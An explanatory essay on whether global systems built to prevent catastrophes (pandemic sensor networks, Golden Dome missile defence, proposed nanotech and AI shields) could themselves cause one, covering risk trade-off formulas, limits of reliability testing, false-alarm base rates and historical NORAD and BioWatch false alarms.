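# Whether global systems built to prevent catastrophe can cause one

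## What a global protective system is and why its own failure matters

A global protective system is a technical system meant to prevent or stop a catastrophe anywhere on Earth. It is usually designed to counter an engineered pandemic, a nuclear attack, self-copying machines that escape control, or an AI system that its makers cannot switch off. Writers have proposed such systems since the 1980s. Most have not been built, though in 2026 governments and research groups are running or building smaller, related systems, mainly against pandemics and missiles.

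A protective system can break like any machine, but it can also do damage while working exactly as its builders intended, for instance by reacting to an attack that never happened. Its added risk is the chance that it causes or worsens a catastrophe. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, calls this collateral risk and counts it against a plan when comparing plans.

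### The five parts

A protective system has sensors, software, a decision rule, communication links and a means of acting. The sensors collect data, such as radar echoes, air samples or sewage. The software uses the data to judge whether there is a threat. The decision rule sets how much evidence each response requires and who, or what, may order it. The links carry data from the sensors and orders to the means of acting, which might be an interceptor, a quarantine, a vaccine, or a switch that cuts power to a data centre.

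Sensors and software can produce a false alarm, which reports a threat that is not there, or a missed event, which is a real threat that the system does not report. Engineers also have to choose a default state, which is what the system does when it loses power, data or contact with its operators. A fail-safe system withholds its dangerous action when it breaks, like train brakes that clamp shut when the air line bursts. A fail-deadly system carries the action out, like a missile force with standing orders to launch if it loses contact with headquarters.

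It is easy to build a protective system and leave out the decision rule. The Center for Health Security (2026), at Johns Hopkins University, describes a scenario in which a detection network finds an unexpected respiratory pathogen in the sewage of three large metropolitan areas. The genetic sequence differs by 15% from known influenza strains, an AI scan flags it as a possible new threat, and the data are ready within 24 hours. The sensors and software have worked, but nobody has settled who judges whether the signal is laboratory contamination, noise or the next pandemic, what threshold triggers which response, or who has the authority to act. The Center believes every system of this kind now in development or use has this problem.

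### Passive and active protection

Passive protection works by being in place. An air filter cleans the air whether or not there is a virus in it, and hardened software (software with fewer openings for an attacker) resists intrusions without detecting them. Active protection detects a threat and then intervenes.

Most plans mix passive and active measures. *BioShield*, Maurer's proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with human extinction, calls for governments to stockpile two reusable respirators for every citizen and to fit strong ultraviolet lamps in the ventilation of aircraft and public places. Alongside these passive measures, it proposes rapid detection of new viruses, full sequencing within hours and software that designs treatments, which together would make an active system. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) sorts defences against pandemics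 into layers called Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat. Withstand is roughly the passive part, and Detect and Combat together are roughly the active part.

Most of the added risk comes from active protection. A filter has no decision rule, so a false alarm can't trigger it. If it fails, the people it protected are usually about as exposed as they would have been without it, and people elsewhere are unaffected. An active system has to keep some drastic power ready for years (to shoot, to confine people, to shut machines down, to release something into the environment) and then use it based on data that may be wrong. It also needs links between its sensors and its means of acting, which can transmit an error as easily as a correct order.

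People can also use such a capability for other purposes. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) considers AI-enhanced surveillance that watches for anyone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to target repression accurately. The tools could also reveal nuclear forces that a state had believed were hidden, which would destabilize deterrence that depends on those forces surviving a first strike.

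The line between passive and active protection is not sharp. Passive measures can fail together if every building contains the same flawed part, and people who trust a filter may take risks they would otherwise avoid. A network that only detects threats falls in between, since it cannot use force but governments may close borders because of what it reports. The claim that active protection carries most of the added risk is based on how the two kinds work and can't be checked against an accident record, because nobody has run an active system on a planetary scale.

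### The proposals and how far they have got

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the idea its first well-known form in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected nanotechnology to produce molecule-sized machines, some able to copy themselves, and proposed "active shields" against the dangerous ones. These shields would be defensive machines that patrol the environment much as an immune system patrols a body. Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit discussed the subject again in a 1991 book that the Foresight Institute hosts online. They assumed that someone would eventually escape regulation and build novel weapons, and they saw regulation mainly as a way to delay this until protective machines were ready. They called building those machines "by far the greatest challenge" the book discussed. The computer scientist Bill Joy later objected that such a shield would itself be extremely dangerous.

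In August 2006 the Lifeboat Foundation launched programmes named BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) lists eleven more as planned, including an AntimatterShield. The names suggested far more than had been built. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), the fund's goal was to pay for one study of whether microscopic replicators that consume the biosphere are a realistic danger. A spokesman ruled out paying for orbiting laser platforms in the near future. The foundation describes a separate bunker programme as a fallback in case BioShield and NanoShield ["fail globally or locally"](S18).

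 The bunkers in the Lifeboat Foundation's plan could be large enough for children to grow up and go to school in them.

Turchin's survey of prevention plans puts "high tech shields" at the last stage of peaceful international cooperation, after a strengthened United Nations, and warns that advanced measures of this sort "may themselves pose risks". It also covers protection against dangerous AI, including the "AI Nanny" suggested by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a system that would be safe by design and would help people manage other global risks. Turchin favours a narrower version, built for surveillance and prediction and unable to improve itself, but admits that the best instrument for preventing the risk is also the main risk. Neither version exists as a working system.

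Work on pandemics has gone further. Older monitoring relies mostly on PCR, a test that finds only the pathogens its users have chosen to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it may catch an organism that nobody has seen before. It used to be slower and much more expensive, but costs have fallen (Center for Health Security, 2026). One American network, CASPER, already uses it on sewage. Between December 2023 and December 2025, CASPER took samples at 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. The Nucleic Acid Observatory uses the data to identify known pathogens and look for signs of genetic engineering. Kaufman (2026), in *Transcript*, recounts how the detection project at the non-profit SecureBio grew from a concept into a running system.

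Air monitoring exists on a smaller scale. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a programme that sampled airport air from October 2023 to August 2024 and recovered genetic material from 30 viral species. A sensor network for the whole United States is still a proposal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that metagenomic sequencing and AI analysis could transform the country's pathogen detection within two to three years. All of these systems consist of sensors and software with no automatic means of acting, and none covers the world.

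The largest sums have gone to missile defence. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned layered defence of the United States. Congress gave it nearly $25 billion through a 2025 budget law, and the programme's deputy director said in November 2026 that it had committed all its funding, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Pentagon wants part of the system working by the summer of 2028 and all of it in 2035, but funding for 2027 is uncertain. The command-and-control system has undergone several tests, but officials have released little detail about them.

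The part in orbit is much less advanced. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors and that flight tests are due to begin in 2027. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) says the constellation ["does not yet exist"]. Golden Dome's price is also disputed. The programme's director puts it at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that would carry out the president's order in full. Golden Dome would protect one country, so it is not strictly a global protective system, but its interceptors would circle the planet, and a mistaken launch could alarm every other nuclear power.

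### Single points of failure, cascades and shared causes

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Some services need one, although the usual advice is to remove them. Geer's *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay on computer security, distinguishes the danger in these services from a second class of danger, the cascade. The root of the Domain Name System, the top of the internet's address book, has to be a single point of failure because everyone must get the same answer from it. For such services, Geer recommends defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the one point, and thinks this depends on willingness to pay for it, not on research.

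In a cascade, failure spreads from part to part through dependencies that nobody had noticed. The service where it starts must be widely used but need not be critical. Spending more to guard one point does not help much. Geer proposes keeping alternative mechanisms that do the same job but fail in different ways.

A global protective system could face both dangers, a single point of failure and a fault shared by many parts. One body may need sole authority to launch interceptors or order a worldwide halt, since two contradictory orders could be worse than none. Thousands of sensors don't need identical software, but buying one version for all of them is cheaper, and a fault in that version could then affect every sensor.

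That last case is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. Suppose two detectors each miss an attack one time in a hundred. If their misses are independent, both miss it one time in ten thousand. If a tenth of each detector's misses instead come from a fault in software they share, both miss it about one time in a thousand, roughly eleven times as often, although neither detector has become worse. The protection comes from independent confirmation, a second check that uses a different physical signal, method and supplier from the first. Golden Dome may have too few different suppliers. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) describes one company, SpaceX, as building nearly every layer of the shield.

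The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his view, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time, so small faults can combine unexpectedly. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly follows the last and nobody can pause the process or substitute another part, which leaves no time to stop the combined faults from spreading. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

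By this measure the proposals differ widely. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains that a space-based interceptor has to ram a missile during its boost phase. That phase lasts only minutes. A sewage-monitoring network that delivers its data within a day leaves time to take a second sample and debate the results.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed their safety to constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to report mistakes. The objection is fair, but it may not apply well to planetary defence. Carrier crews launch aircraft every day and learn from small errors, whereas a planetary defence system might act against a real threat once in fifty years, or never. A weakness in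 Perrow's own argument is that it offers no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so he can predict that accidents will happen but not how often.

### Why global reach changes the problem

Recovery from a disaster normally depends on people and equipment the disaster didn't reach. Fire crews drive in from the next county, hospitals in another city take the patients, and engineers restore a network from machines that never received the faulty program. Geer compares stopping a cascade to stopping a forest fire, which requires an "otherwise uninvolved area" that the fire cannot cross.

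A global protective system tends to leave no area outside its control. Turchin points out that if control were uneven across the world, the gaps would become "havens" for dangerous activity. A virus needs only one place to start, so a system with even one gap may not protect against it. But the places outside the system are also the ones its failure would leave untouched, and fewer of them remain as its coverage becomes more complete.

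Liu and colleagues treat existential risk as the product of hazard (the outside danger), vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm) and exposure (the extent of contact between the two). A protective system is meant to reduce the hazard. But if every country comes to depend on the same system, it may increase vulnerability and exposure, and the overall risk can then rise even while the original threat shrinks.

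A protective system can cover the whole world without being identical everywhere. Countries could watch for the same pathogen with different sensors from different suppliers, and each could decide for itself how to respond. If a detection network failed everywhere at once, the world might be no worse off than before the network existed, provided that people had kept up other ways of noticing an outbreak. The danger is greatest when the same component runs everywhere and can act everywhere at once. How much of a protective system needs to work this way is both an engineering and a political question, and the answer may differ for a virus, a missile and an AI system.

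## Comparing the risk a system removes with the risk it adds

A system that prevents some catastrophes and causes others is worth having only if it prevents more than it causes. Let p be the yearly chance of the catastrophe it guards against, e the share of cases it would prevent, and q the yearly chance that the system itself causes an equally bad catastrophe. Without the system, the yearly chance of catastrophe is p. With it, (1 − e) × p still gets through and the system adds q. (Both could happen in one year, but that is rare enough to ignore when p and q are small.) The total comes out below p only if

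e × p > q

Suppose the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year (p) and the system would stop half of all cases (e). Then e × p is 0.05%, so the system must cause a catastrophe less than once in 2,000 years. If p is only 0.01%, the limit drops to 0.005%, or once in 20,000 years. The rarer the threat, the safer the system has to be, so any other measure that makes the threat rarer, such as an effective treaty, also tightens the limit.

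These values of p are plausible. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) cites a risk analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year. For some threats p is far lower. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) puts the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion a year. Even a perfect defence against such asteroids would do net harm if it raised the yearly chance of an equally bad catastrophe by more than one in a billion.

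*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) makes this comparison for a real proposal. Nuclear explosives might push an asteroid off course, but a programme that keeps them ready might also make nuclear war or other violent conflict more likely. Baum judged that the programme would tend to increase total risk, but had low confidence in this judgment because it is unclear whether nuclear weapons raise the risk of violent conflict, by making major wars worse, or lower it, by deterring them.

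For pandemics, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the estimates of 46 experts. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Here p is 1.25% and e is 68%, so the two measures remove 0.85 percentage points of risk a year. They would fail the test only if they caused a disaster of that size more often than about once in 118 years, and it is hard to see how screening orders could cause one.

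These are opinions, though, and the same experts were wrong about an easier question. Most of them expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model did so by April 2025.

### Unequal damage and side effects

The simple inequality assumes that the system's failure would do as much damage as the catastrophe it prevents, and that nobody changes their behaviour because of it. A fuller version is

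e × p > k × q + d + r

Here k is the damage from the system's failure divided by the damage from the original catastrophe, d is the yearly chance of catastrophe that returns because people dropped other defences, and r is the yearly chance that rivals' reactions add. In the first example, the system had to add less than 0.05% a year to pass the test. If d and r are each 0.02%, that leaves 0.01%, so a failure as bad as the original catastrophe must be rarer than once in 10,000 years. If d and r together exceed 0.05%, the system fails the test even if it never malfunctions.

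The smaller k is, the higher the limit on q, so a failure that did a tenth of the damage could happen ten times as often. The same trade-off applies when risk is measured in expected deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research group GovAI, estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. A protective system that removed all of this extra risk would cause as many expected deaths as it prevented if its own failures killed 1.2 million people once a century, or 120 million once in 10,000 years.

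Many people would not consider those last two outcomes equally bad. If a failure could end civilization and the original threat could not, a ratio of deaths understates k because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Choosing k is partly a moral judgment, so better engineering data won't settle it.

### What a clean record can prove

A system's operators might hope to show that q is low enough by running the system for years without a disaster. The chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − q)^T. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than q, they need a disaster-free run so long that a system with rate q would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Solving (1 − q)^T = 0.05 gives T of about 3/q, which statisticians call the rule of three.

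| Yearly chance of the catastrophe (p) | Limit on q if e is 50% | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | once in 200 years | 600 |
| 0.1% | once in 2,000 years | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | once in 20,000 years | 60,000 |

Thirty years without a failure would rule out only failure rates above roughly 10% a year, which is 200 times the limit in the middle row. A system that failed once in 200 years on average would be ten times too dangerous for that row, yet it would have an 86% chance of running for thirty years without failing. The system's benefits would be just as hard to detect, because with p at 0.1%, there would be a 97% chance of thirty years without a catastrophe even without the system.

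A different statistical method gives much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, a failure-free period gives only even odds that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. By their formula, the chance of failure in the year after thirty failure-free years is about 3%, and it falls to 0.05% only after some 2,000 failure-free years. An observer who starts with more confidence needs fewer failure-free years, but that confidence needs a scientific basis. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours with only a thousand hours of testing must already believe in that median when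 the test begins.

Engineers first met this problem in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. They called any failure rate below one in ten million per hour "ultrareliability". The 0.05% a year in the middle row is about one in 17 million per hour, so a planetary system would also have to meet that standard, at least for failures that cause catastrophe.

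Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. They also cite a study of some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires another long run without failures.

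A developer's good reputation gives limited assurance about its next system. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their reliability target. If nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success. Those odds are good enough for most purchases, but a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is high for a system that could kill millions. Few developers can show even ten earlier successes of this kind.

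### What copies and simulations can add

Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut Butler and Finelli's test time from 1.14 million years to 114, but they note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

If a protective system were made up of separate national systems, each would add to its operating record. Over thirty years, 200 countries would accumulate 6,000 system-years, the number in the middle row of the table. A record without failures would then be good evidence about failures that strike one country at a time. It would provide almost no evidence about common-cause failures, such as a mishandled date or a solar storm that disables all 200 systems at once, because for those it would count as only thirty years of experience.

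Using several different programs to check one another has a similar limit. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

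Simulation is more useful for slow systems. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it in real time is impractical. A detection network that reaches one decision a day makes only about 2.2 million decisions in 6,000 years. If a computer can simulate each decision in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes two and a half days. Butler and Finelli accepted that engineers can measure very high reliability in a slow system that they can test much faster than real time. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input and that checking each answer may take longer still, but a day between decisions leaves plenty of time for both. Missile defence is much more like the flight computer, because it has to follow a target continuously for minutes.

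The difficulty is then in the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after twenty years and found that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The limit on confidence was now whether testers could trust the software that runs the tests and the method of deciding which answers are right. This is a serious problem for a pandemic network, because someone has to invent the sewage data that an engineered virus would produce. If the testers and the system's designers share a wrong idea of what such a virus looks like, the system will pass two million tests and still fail to detect a real one.

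Ord and colleagues show how to calculate how much a possible flaw in the argument behind a risk estimate matters. The estimate holds only if the argument is sound, so the full probability of catastrophe is the risk if the argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by how likely that case is. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the full probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

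The same calculation applies to a simulated test. Suppose the test shows a failure rate of 0.01% a year, well inside the 0.05% limit. If there is a 1% chance that the simulation was badly unrepresentative, and the system would then fail 10% of the time each year, the combined rate is about 0.11%, more than twice the limit. The 1% and the 10% are illustrative, but 1% is not too high an allowance for error. One statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. A second, independent line of evidence reduces the risk of error because both would have to be wrong at once.

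The limit on what testing can prove depends on the system, which might be a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown circuit or a vast air traffic network. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

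### Plans that become the catastrophe

Turchin judges whole plans for preventing global catastrophe by how much they change the total probability of catastrophe for each dollar spent. This depends on a plan's chance of success, its opportunity cost and its collateral risk. Opportunity cost here means the chance that the plan stops other plans from working. For example, giving up advanced technology would rule out settling space. Collateral risk includes a nanotechnology shield going wrong, a world government turning into a reckless dictatorship, or space stations leading to space weapons.

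Turchin personally estimates the chance of success at 10% for preventing a catastrophe by some version of "Plan A", 1% for surviving one in refuges or space colonies, and below 0.01% for leaving records that a later civilization might use to revive humans. For each estimate, he assumes that nobody carries out any other plan and that catastrophe is certain without any plan.

That second assumption matters because if catastrophe is certain anyway, a plan that backfires only replaces one catastrophe with another, perhaps earlier, and almost any collateral risk is acceptable. But if the chance of catastrophe over the same period is 1%, a plan with a 10% chance of preventing it removes only 0.1 percentage points of risk, and a collateral risk of 0.2% would make it harmful. Turchin gives no figure for collateral risk, so we can't yet use the scheme to rank plans by their net effect. It does explain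 how a plan that is less likely to succeed could still be better overall. World government and a powerful friendly AI might have high chances of success, but both could fail catastrophically, whereas Turchin thinks using old nuclear submarines as refuges adds no risk.

Whether to take a risk also depends largely on how desperate the situation already is. In what Baum calls the "great downside dilemma", civilization must decide whether to take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it works out but may destroy civilization if it does not. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy, comfortable person should refuse, but someone poor and dying of a disease that the money could cure might reasonably play. The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 faced this dilemma. Some feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.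 They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, wrote that further work on the question was "highly desirable", and went ahead.

Baum asks whether to launch an artificial general intelligence (an AI capable across a wide range of subjects) that has a 50% chance of killing everyone, if humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Comparing only the probabilities favors launching by ten percentage points, but the AI's danger would come soon after launch, while the 60% might be spread over centuries in which people could find a safer way to reduce it. Baum leaves the question open and suggests that improving the general human condition would make such gambles less tempting.

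Baum is more definite about cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere. If civilization could endure the worst of ordinary global warming but would collapse if the cooling stopped abruptly, it may be best to abstain, however unlikely the abrupt stop is. This treats k as almost infinite. Taken strictly, the rule would forbid any protective system with the slightest chance of ending civilization, even one that prevented a hundred such endings for each one it caused. The rule makes sense only where civilization could survive the original threat. It might not survive an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI, in which case both sides of the inequality contain the same loss and the choice depends on the probabilities.

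### Whether the numbers are too uncertain to use

Nobody knows p, e or q for a planetary system to within a factor of ten, and some engineers think it is better not to pretend otherwise. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect see numerical reliability targets for design faults as "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an example from particle physics, in which a physicist at a conference on catastrophic risk spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far larger than the number, which therefore carries almost no information.

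A government that declines to build a protective system because the risk the system would add is unknown has accepted the risk it would remove, which is often unknown as well. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. Littlewood and Strigini count it as a benefit that a calculation may show how little reason there is for confidence in a system.

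Applying the inequality also takes less precision than the objection implies. Suppose experts' estimates of p range from 0.01% to 1%, and they agree that the system would stop half of all cases. The system is then worth having under every estimate if it causes a catastrophe less often than once in 20,000 years, and under none if it causes one more often than once in 200 years. Between those rates the answer depends on p, and more research on the threat is worth funding. Outside them, a believable upper bound on q is enough.

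An upper bound on the added risk can come from a system's design instead of its record. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 occasions when it has to act, whatever its makers claimed. If designers made the same assumption about software that might wrongly order a drastic response, the 0.05% limit would allow the software to decide alone on only five occasions a year. For more occasions than that, a separate check, such as a second laboratory or a human officer, would have to stop most of the wrong orders. A NASA paper on *design for validation* gives the general rule that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

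Physics can sometimes provide the bound. The astronomer Carl Sagan worried that technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, replies that a defender can push an asteroid almost anywhere, while an attacker has to hit one small planet and others would have months to push the asteroid away again. This argument doesn't depend on accident statistics, though it might weaken if people settled other parts of the solar system. A comparable argument is harder to find for a system that can confine whole populations or shut down the world's computers, because the action that makes such a system useful also does the damage. Designers of these systems may do better to reduce k by limiting how much of the world a single order can reach.

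## False alarms and missed events in detection

Every order a protective system gives starts with a sensor reading, and a wrong reading can lead the system to miss a real event or respond to a false one. Missed events lower e, the share of catastrophes the system prevents, and false alarms raise q, the chance that the system causes one. Engineers can usually reduce either kind of error, but reducing both at once is much harder.

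### Setting the threshold

A sensor measures a quantity, such as the brightness of a patch of infrared light or the amount of a certain DNA sequence on an air filter. That quantity also fluctuates for harmless reasons, so the software raises an alarm only when a reading exceeds a threshold.

Suppose harmless readings follow a bell curve and a real event raises the reading by four standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical fluctuation). The table gives the threshold in standard deviations above the average harmless reading.

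| Threshold | False alarms per million tests | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 2% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 4 | 32 | 50% |
| 4.75 | 1 | 77% |

Moving the alarm threshold reduces false alarms or missed events only by increasing the other. To have one false alarm per million tests and still catch 90% of real events, designers need an event to raise the reading by about six standard deviations. That takes a better sensor, a larger sample or a second source of information.

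American missile warning satellites look for the heat of a burning rocket motor, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called the balance between missing a launch and overwhelming staff with false alarms "a continuing problem". In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless readings or sensors that technicians had adjusted, and another 78 about possible threats. Only two alarms that year reached the next stage, a conference with senior commanders, and neither was an attack. The military could keep the threshold this low because officers responded to an alarm by first discussing it.

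### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Consider a network that tests for a biological attack at 1,000 sites every day. One test in a million gives a false positive, there is one real attack per century, and the network detects 90% of attacks. It runs about 365,000 tests a year and so produces about 0.37 false alarms a year, or one every two years and nine months. Real alarms come at 0.009 a year, one every 111 years. The chance that any given alarm is real is

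0.009 / (0.009 + 0.365) ≈ 2%

The alarm is still useful. Before it sounded, the chance of an attack that day was about one in 36,500. Now it is about one in 40, which is more than enough reason to take another sample. But because false alarms are 40 times as common as real ones, closing a city is justified only if doing so in a real attack prevents at least 40 times as much harm as doing so in a false alarm causes.

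Adding a second, independent test that passes one in 1,000 false alarms and 90% of real ones cuts false alarms to one in about 2,700 years. An alarm that passes both tests is real about 96% of the time. But each test misses a tenth of the attacks that reach it, so the share of missed attacks rises from 10% to 19%. Designers can reduce that share by loosening the first test. If it caught 97% of attacks but gave ten false positives per million, the network would miss about 13% of attacks, and 70% of confirmed alarms would be real. The second laboratory would have fewer than four alarms a year to check. These figures hold only if the two tests share no faults.

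### Nuclear false alarms from 1960 to 1980

On 5 October 1960, days after a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, the moon rose into its beams. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the radar detected something crossing its lower beam and, 20 minutes later, its upper one. The display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, went to level five, then the highest alarm level. But the computer predicted no points of impact, so the staff treated the alarm as false. An official study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, confirms this and adds that Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also treated the alarm as false. Popular versions are more dramatic. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that the radar indicated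 a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, a figure that appears in neither official account.

After engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, vehicles near the antennas and signal generators used for maintenance set off alarms. Satellites and their debris later did the same. Engineers fixed each problem only after it had caused a false alarm. Any new kind of detector will probably go through a similar period of false alarms, as Soviet warning satellites did in 1983, when sunlight on clouds looked like missile launches.

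The false alarm of 9 November 1979 began in NORAD's computers. According to the U.S. Space Force, a planned test of new software was meant to simulate a third world war on an offline backup system. The simulated attack somehow reached the live displays, where it stayed for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In a memorandum explaining the incident to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Odom (1979), a White House aide, passed the memorandum on in *NORAD False Alarm*. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, records that ten fighters took off, and that the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard.

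The error came to light because SAC and the Pentagon's command centre received some readings directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers there could see that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Reaching a firm conclusion took under six minutes according to Brown, and eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported four months later that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure.

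In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of those zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

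On 3 June, at 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes the screen also showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The incident lasted 32 minutes, although officers had concluded much earlier that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the command posts had different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles, because its data came by another route.

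Three days later, the false numbers came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. A program change meant to catch a repeat did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

A famous story about the 1979 false alarm may describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dated the call to November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit June 1980 better.

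Reviewers disagreed somewhat about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, said in 1985 testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because crews can start a bomber's engines too early without anyone being close to ordering an attack.

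All of these alarms came when nobody had a particular reason to expect an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that they could have turned out worse during serious tension with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. The base-rate calculation supports him. If a crisis raised the expected frequency of attacks in the biological example from one a century to one a year, an alarm from the same network would be real about 71% of the time instead of 2%. Officers who know this will rightly be readier to believe an alarm in a crisis, but a chip is just as likely to break then as at any other time.

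### BioWatch

BioWatch, the US network for detecting airborne biological attacks, began operating in 2003. Jefferson Public Radio (2015) describes air collectors in 30 cities, on rooftops and in subways and airports. Workers remove the filters by hand and check them for pathogens, which takes up to 36 hours. Between 2003 and 2014 the network produced 149 false alarms, about one a month, and no confirmed detection of an attack.

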